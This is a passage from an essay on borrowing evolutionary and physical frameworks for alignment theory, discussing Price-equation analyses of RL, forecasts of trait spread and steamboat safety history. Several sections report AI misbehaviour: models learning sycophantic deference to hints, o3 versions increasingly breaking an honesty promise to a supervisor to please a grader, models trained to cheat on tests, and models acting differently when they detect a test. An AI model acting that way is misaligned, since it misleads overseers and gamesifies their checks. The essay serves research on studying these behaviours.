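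Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy, here meaning deference to the hint, using two versions of each of 512 questions, which hinted at different wrong answers. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The effect was near zero for models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The total change calculated from the covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

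The dividing line makes sense, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that is bad at arithmetic therefore earns twice the reward of guessing by copying a hint that is right half the time. But then the sycophancy doesn't really count as a hitchhiker, because it was earning the reward.

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy that sifts balls through holes to distinguish the trait that selection acts on from traits that accompany it. If the smallest balls are all green, the balls that reach the bottom are green, but they were selected for being small. The covariance between a trait and success can't show whether the trait causes success or only accompanies it. An experimenter can find out by changing only the trait. In 1982 Malte Andersson did this with long-tailed widowbirds, shortening some males' tails and gluing the cut feathers onto other males to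 lengthen theirs. The males with lengthened tails won more mates, which suggests that the tails were helping, although Soubki and colleagues offer them as an example of hitchhiking.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked 15 of 32,768 features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base: five strongly associated with correct answers to arithmetic word problems, five associated with wrong answers and five with no association. They then trained the model for 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

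Internal traits can have a transmission term, because training may change how the model represents the same text. Soubki and colleagues ruled this out by training only the layers after the one they measured. The calculated changes matched the measured ones with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

### A fit that was guaranteed

A correlation of 0.98 would be impressive for a theory that could have been wrong. But the Price equation is an identity. When a trait's score for each answer is fixed, the selection term is

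avg(ωs) − avg(s)

where s is the score and both averages are over answers from the old model. Multiplying each answer by ω converts an average for the old model into an average for the new one, so avg(ωs) is simply the new model's average score. The experiment therefore estimated one number in two ways, by reweighting old answers and by collecting new ones. With unlimited samples the correlation and the slope would both be exactly 1, for any trait and any reward, and even if somebody had changed the weights at random.

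The estimates can still disagree if the sample is too small. Suppose a training step raises an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 answers sampled from the old model don't include it, so the reweighted estimate would probably miss the change. The close fit shows that Soubki and colleagues sampled enough and that no single step changed the model too abruptly for their method. It doesn't test the equation itself, because a poor fit would have been evidence of a sampling problem.

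The equation also cannot predict the next training step, because calculating ω requires the model that step produces, and anyone who has that model can measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the equation as an accounting mechanism, not a way to forecast training.

Some of their other results could have turned out differently. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The starting association therefore partly predicted the direction of change but not its size.

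Biologists have argued over the same issue for two decades. Hamilton used Price's equation in 1970 to rework his theory of why animals help their relatives, and many theorists followed. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who works on evolution, objected in 2005 that one can't derive anything about what will evolve by rewriting a change in this form. If the vixens' litter sizes had been due to chance alone, the table would still give a selection term of 1 and the equation would still balance. To find out whether floppy ears and litter size are really connected, a biologist needs a statistical test and a model of how the two could be connected.

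The biologists Steven Frank and Andy Gardner reply that nobody should expect the equation to replace such models. In their view, it separates selection from other sources of change and shows what different models have in common. The two sides agree on the algebra and disagree mostly about how much credit the equation deserves when a theorist reaches a useful result by adding further assumptions.

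Animal breeders have long made such an addition. When weighted by their number of cubs, the vixens in the example average 4, which is 1 above the original mean, and the cubs average 0.5 above that mean. The ratio of the cubs' difference to the vixens', 0.5, is the "realised heritability". If it stays the same, choosing parents 0.8 above the next generation's average should give cubs 0.4 above that average. The forecast would fail if the heritability had changed.

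For language models, the equation is useful mainly for tracing a change to its source. The selection term is the average of (ω − 1)(s − s̄), so each answer contributes to it separately. In the fox example, half of the selection term comes from A, which had no cubs, and half from D, which had four. A developer who sees sycophancy rising could look up the answers that contribute most. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and suggest subtracting a penalty for them from the reward.

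### Forecasting a behaviour

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. The training method, which Soubki and colleagues also used, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward compared with the rest of the group. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers and those answers have an average advantage of Ā, each batch raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by κηπĀ, where the constant κη depends on the training settings.

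Advantages within a group add up to zero, so answers without the behaviour receive an equal push downwards. If g is the gap between the two average advantages, the log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), change at the rate

dL/dt = 2κηg π(1 − π)

In the ordinary replicator equation, a constant gap in payoff changes the log-odds at a constant rate. The extra factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours change frequency more slowly, because they seldom appear in a batch. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, compared with about twice as long under the ordinary equation.

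Using a constant from a single run, the equation predicted how much the reward would rise on other training goals and how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. These predictions could have failed, so their success is better evidence than a correlation of 0.98 with an identity. *Beam Model Technical Report* also finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning is informative but not enough, since training can change it dramatically. But the method needs a measured starting share, which nobody can measure for a behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.

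### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Alignment researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. During training, such a model can be indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* informally describes how such patterns of thought might spread. In this account, training selects a pattern by its consequences, and the pattern's chances also depend on how likely it was beforehand, much as in the Beam equation.

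Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments into quantitative form. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. To the extent that a decomposition is true by definition, a good fit is again weak evidence. But the framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, and this prediction is not true by definition.

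An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. In each training environment, the model being trained either reasons about the reward or relies on a local habit, and it improves at whichever it uses. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, local habits do not carry over at all, and an attempt elsewhere is worth 5% as much practice for the general strategy as one in the same environment. Counting every attempt as practice for both, each environment gets:

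| Environments | Practice for the local habit | Practice for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 100 | 595 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 510 |

Both columns fall, but the local habit's column falls far more. In the full toy model, reward-seeking needs more environments to win if it is rarer at the start, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations in which environments differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same pattern, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and carried over between environments at least as well as local skills did.

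The post says that many of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, its model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at a task by habit does not improve the reward-seeking approach. One of the readers who objected wanted the model to include the effort of learning a skill, and noted that arithmetic also works across many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly favour honest general skills, and the toy model cannot be used to determine how much of the benefit would go to reward-seeking.

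### OpenAI's o3 and Olmo 3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. OpenAI, whose researchers took part, describes the documents as imitation papers, news articles and textbooks. Both copies are then given the same task, and the more they differ, the more the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Putting the claims in the prompt would be less reliable, because the model might disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

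Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
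|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also tended to be more sensitive to the grader in 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, sensitivity changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more influenced by any document. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

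These results show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, as the theory predicts. They don't test the prediction about variety, because all the versions came from one run and the later ones differed in how much training they had received. *Physics of RL* defines a reward-seeker partly by its reasoning, while Højmark and colleagues measure what the model does, whether or not its reasoning mentions a grader. In their tests, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts but acted to please one in 39% to 42%.

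Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader preferences stated in the documents, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

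Perhaps Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, or Olmo knows less about graders. Any of these explanations would let the theory stand, so each needs independent evidence, just as the gene-flow explanation for the desert spiders did. A fair test would train copies of one model, some on few environments and others on many, with the same amount of compute for each, and measure how sensitive each copy is to the grader.

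### The evolutionary imports and the criteria

| Import | Measurable | Assumptions | Reinterpreted | Could have proved false | Knew both fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Yes, by sampling | Almost none | Yes | No | Some |
| Replicator-type forecast | Yes, for behaviours common enough to sample | Tested through its forecasts | Yes | Yes | Not evident |
| Toy model of reward-seeking | Only in part so far | Stated, several unrealistic | Yes | Yes | Not evident |
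| Trait Selection Decomposition | Designed to be | Checked in several set-ups | Yes | The prediction about variety, yes | Not evident |

The informal analogy with human evolution would do worse than any of these because it has no quantities to measure. The Price equation needs almost no assumptions, so it applies to every training run and rules nothing out.

A mathematical identity can still lead to a lasting result, as when biologists used one to test whether the fine timing of a fly's neural spikes is noise. Researchers would need to use trait hitchhiking in a similar way. For example, they could use it to show which of two suspected parts of the training data is making a model more sycophantic, then train the model again without that part to see whether the sycophancy goes away.

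## How far alignment resembles the fields that borrowed before

The criteria used to grade alignment's imports come from biology, physics and psychology. Applying them to alignment theory depends on an argument with two premises:

1. Past transfers lasted when researchers could measure the framework's quantities, tested its doubtful assumptions and drew consequences from it that could have proved false.
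2. Alignment theory is enough like the fields that received those transfers.

If both hold, an alignment import that meets the conditions is likelier to last than one that doesn't.

Hindsight and the choice of cases weaken the first premise. The second premise is an analogy, so by Bartha's rule a difference between alignment and the earlier fields matters only if it affects the relationship the conclusion depends on. The conditions helped those fields because they let researchers discover their mistakes. A difference would therefore undermine the ranking if it hid mistakes, but not if it only made every borrowed framework less likely to succeed.

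### Systems that nobody has built

Flies and wasps existed before anyone applied mathematics to them, but some alignment theory concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Some researchers compare this to curing a disease that has not appeared, when there are no patients to examine or treat. They conclude that experiments carry less weight here than usual and that alignment also needs other ways of producing knowledge, such as those of theoretical computer science.

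One of these is reduction. If any solution to problem A would also solve problem B, then a proof that B is impossible shows that A is impossible too. Alignment researchers have used this idea to defend Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimises it hard. For example, a runner who is rewarded for putting on running shoes could spend all day putting them on and taking them off. Critics object that people's values keep changing, so there is no fixed goal for the measure to depart from. Defenders reply that a fixed goal should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if optimisation misses the fixed goal, it should miss the moving one too. A computer scientist would have to prove that the moving goal is harder, but in alignment this step is only a disputed intuition.

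Theory has also come before the data in biology. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that genes are an irregular crystal carrying a code. *The power of theory in the life sciences* notes that Schrödinger had no new biological data but strongly influenced later experiments. Experimenters could test such theories because genes were already present in every cell. Matthaei and Nirenberg refuted the comma-free code five years after Crick's note on it. It may not be possible to test a theory about a future AI system until somebody builds the system, which could be too late.

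Others reply that present models already show relevant behaviour, such as o3's growing tendency to please its grader. Researchers can also examine these models far more closely than biologists can examine a brain. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) concedes that physicists' search for tractable models often loosened the connection between their theories and real brains. About twenty years ago, some physicists began to set the couplings of an Ising model from recordings, using each neuron's average activity and the correlation between each pair. They could then predict patterns among larger groups without further adjustment, and in some networks the predictions were remarkably accurate. Alignment researchers who work at an AI developer, or on an open model, can record every neuron from the start, copy the network and train it again.

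Alignment therefore closely resembles the earlier fields when its theories are about models in use. For theories about later systems, researchers can at least practise forecasting from one model to the next, though such forecasts can fail even between similar models. The correction for a reward model's bias toward long answers, for example, carried over to a larger Gemma model but did little for Llama.

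### Rare failures

Evolutionary game theory became established by explaining why most animal fights do little harm. Honeybee queens are an exception. They fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara report that later models account for this by predicting that dangerous fighting evolves when winning now is worth much more than any later chance to reproduce. Biologists could use such exceptions to improve the theory, but in alignment an exception might be the disaster that the theory was supposed to prevent.

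Ordinary testing cannot easily rule out rare failures. If a model fails each task independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.03%. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 of them. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

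In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that as accidents become more destructive, engineers must put more effort into preventing the first one, because the harm may be too great to accept as a way of learning. This limits what the inference from history can show. A framework could last for decades as a good description of typical networks and still not make AI safe, because safety also depends on the worst cases. The theorems about debate are meant to cover these, since they allow for a dishonest debater who looks for the judge's weak points. The learning coefficient describes how a network's average loss responds to changes in its weights, so it can miss a rare disaster.

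### How long the earlier transfers took

| Transfer | Early import | First lasting result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information theory in biology | Quastler's symposium, 1952 | Information in a fly's neural spikes, 1998 | 46 years |
| Game theory in evolutionary biology | Lewontin's games against nature, 1961 | Evolutionarily stable strategy, 1973 | 12 years |
| Statistical physics in neural networks | Little's memory model, 1974 | Storage limit of Hopfield's network, 1985 | 11 years |

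Other choices of dates are defensible. Using Hamilton's 1967 work on sex ratios would halve the delay for game theory, although Leimar and McNamara point out that sex ratio theory began independently of game theory. For information theory, *Perception and Reality* reports that Attneave and Barlow applied Shannon's framework to vision within a few years, starting a line of work on efficient coding. *Information Theory, Living Systems, and Communication Engineering* credits Lila Gatlin with the first thorough connection to living systems, in 1971. Starting from her work would also shorten the delay. The delay for statistical physics is three years if we start from Hopfield's paper, but about thirty if we wait for the first close match with recordings from real neurons.

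Past transfers often showed very little progress halfway through. The physicist Hubert Yockey organised another symposium on information theory in biology in the 1950s, and *Bacteria as computers making computers* reports that it went well but was soon forgotten. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* finds very few papers on games and biology in the decade after Lewontin's paper.

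Alignment researchers may not have 11 or 12 years to wait for an import's first lasting result. With that delay, debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, would produce one in 2029 or 2030, and the local learning coefficient, which dates from 2023, in 2034 or 2035. Leveson wrote in 2004 that new technologies reached the market in two to three years and might be obsolete in five. If AI systems change that fast, many imports would come too late for the systems they were meant to explain.

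*Wei Dai's Shortform* criticises early safety researchers for neglecting the possibility that alignment cannot be solved in time without a long pause in AI development. The delays in past transfers give this worry some support, because they make any borrowed framework less likely to arrive in time. They don't reverse the ranking, and if anything they favour frameworks that somebody can test this year.

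### When AI systems do the research

People did the work in all three cases, and AI systems can now do some of it. They can prove hard theorems and help choose experiments, so future transfers might take less time. The time saved would depend on which steps caused the earlier delays.

Faster proofs would have saved little time in the earlier transfers. Shannon published the mathematics of information in 1948, but biologists needed long recordings before they could apply it to a neuron. The condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy takes two lines, and the difficult step was choosing the right players. Calculating the storage limit did require hard mathematics. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* calls this calculation one of the main breakthroughs of statistical physics in other fields. A later calculation raised the figure from 0.138 to 0.144. But physicists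 already had the replica method, so even this step was quick. If proofs had taken a tenth of a 12-year delay, producing them instantly would have saved about 14 months.

Three cases suggest that better theorem-proving will not by itself give alignment theory better mappings, though nobody has measured this directly. A computer can check every step of a proof without any evidence that a symbol named "human intent" stands for what people intend. Baseless mappings can yield exact results, such as Losada's threshold for positive emotions, which was given to four decimal places. Easier proofs might even do harm by producing such results faster than anyone can test the mappings.

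AI systems' help with experiments could matter more. Hammerstein and Riechert spent years measuring the payoffs of desert spiders, while alignment researchers can train a small network in hours. If AI systems also choose the experiments well, the step that delayed biologists most could become fairly quick. But scoring an experiment on a task with a known goal is easier than deciding whether a mapping is right. People would also be relying on AI systems' judgement to find out whether such systems do what people intend.

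### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Jesse Hoogland draws a more hopeful comparison, to steam engines, in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers first improved the engines by trial and error. After a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before the theory of thermodynamics. Hoogland compares the valves to the safeguards on today's AI models, and the pressure tests to checks for dangerous abilities. The counterpart to thermodynamics, which is still missing, would explain how training data shapes what a model learns.

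Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published a general theory of heat engines in 1824. He compared heat passing from a hot body to a cold one with water falling onto a wheel. On this view, the available work depends on the amount of heat and the size of the drop in temperature. According to *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008), engineers already knew the practical conclusions, and the book had almost no influence on scientists at the time. Carnot also wrongly assumed that heat is an indestructible fluid. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius showed that Carnot's main theorem holds without this assumption, and the corrected version became the second law of thermodynamics.

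Whether this theory made steam engines safe is more doubtful. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 170 °C and exhaust at 100 °C, that is 16%. Nothing in the formula describes the boiler. The tension in a boiler's wall is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. Boilers on American river steamboats were typically 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the iron had to withstand 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If corrosion removed half the wall, the tension would double.

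A speech in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, blames the Norwich accident, which killed eleven people, on a badly made boiler and someone who insisted on weighing down the safety valve. Leveson writes that engineers learned about thermodynamics quickly while the causes of boiler explosions remained obscure. In this account, accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood how steam builds up in a boiler, well after the middle of the century.

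Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, give a different impression. They estimated how far people travelled on steamboats on the western rivers of the United States. Combining their yearly figures gives:

| Years | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 38 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 8.7 |
| 1856–60 | 25 | 1.8 |

Before 1852, travel became much safer per mile, but explosions quadrupled because people travelled so much more. AI failures could also increase in total, even as models become more reliable, if people use them for far more tasks.

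Langlois and colleagues attribute the early gains partly to many small improvements, such as a pump that kept filling the boiler while the boat was docked. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved the popular idea that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen and then explode. In 1852 Congress required a yearly test of each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, and the rate of explosions dropped further. Clausius had corrected Carnot's theory only two years earlier, so thermodynamics can hardly explain most of this progress.

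The pressure test did rely on some theory. The tension in a boiler's walls rises with pressure, so a boiler that holds at 165 pounds should also hold at 110, at least until it corrodes or overheats. Nobody knows of a similar ordering for AI, in which passing one hard test would guarantee good behaviour in every easier case. A theory that supplied such an ordering would be very valuable, even if it did not resemble thermodynamics.

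Steamboat engineers could also learn from dozens of explosions. AI developers cannot rely on learning this way if a single failure could be irreversible, and that possibility is a better argument for developing theory than the history of steam is.

### Many frameworks or more experiments

Researchers disagree about how to use the time available. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, which is trying to recruit outside experts, also favours borrowing from many fields. Others hope that several imperfect approaches will cover each other's gaps.

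It is hard to predict which field will benefit from a framework, and that is a reason to try many. Grodwohl and Parker recount that economists, the intended audience for game theory, at first showed little interest. Applied mathematicians working on military problems were the first to use it extensively. If ten imports each had an independent 10% chance of producing a lasting result, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 10% is invented, and publication studies suggest that work crossing fields has low returns on average.

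Some safety researchers prefer to focus on experiments because they doubt that anyone can state realistic assumptions for a theorem about safety. In their example, a designer proves that a bridge will withstand any load below some limit, but the bridge collapses because the wind makes it swing at its natural frequency, an effect the designer had not considered. Defenders of theory answer that this effect, called resonance, follows from the equations of motion, so a good theory would have revealed it without anyone thinking of it first. They add that researchers can learn little about a large system from an experiment on a small one unless a theory connects the two.

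The history of steamboats supports the experimenters' view of where most of the safety came from, and the pressure test supports the theorists' view of why a test can be trusted. In alignment, a paper that proposes a new mapping takes little work to write, especially with AI, while training and testing large models is expensive. Researchers will therefore be tempted to import more frameworks than anyone can check.

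A large collection of frameworks also gives less protection than it seems to if they all depend on the same assumption. Leveson gives the example of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software in case one failed. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions. Expected utility theory, the off-switch game and most principal-agent models all assume an agent with stable preferences. If trained models lack stable preferences, all three could fail together, so one good experiment on that assumption might be more useful than a fourth framework that shares it.
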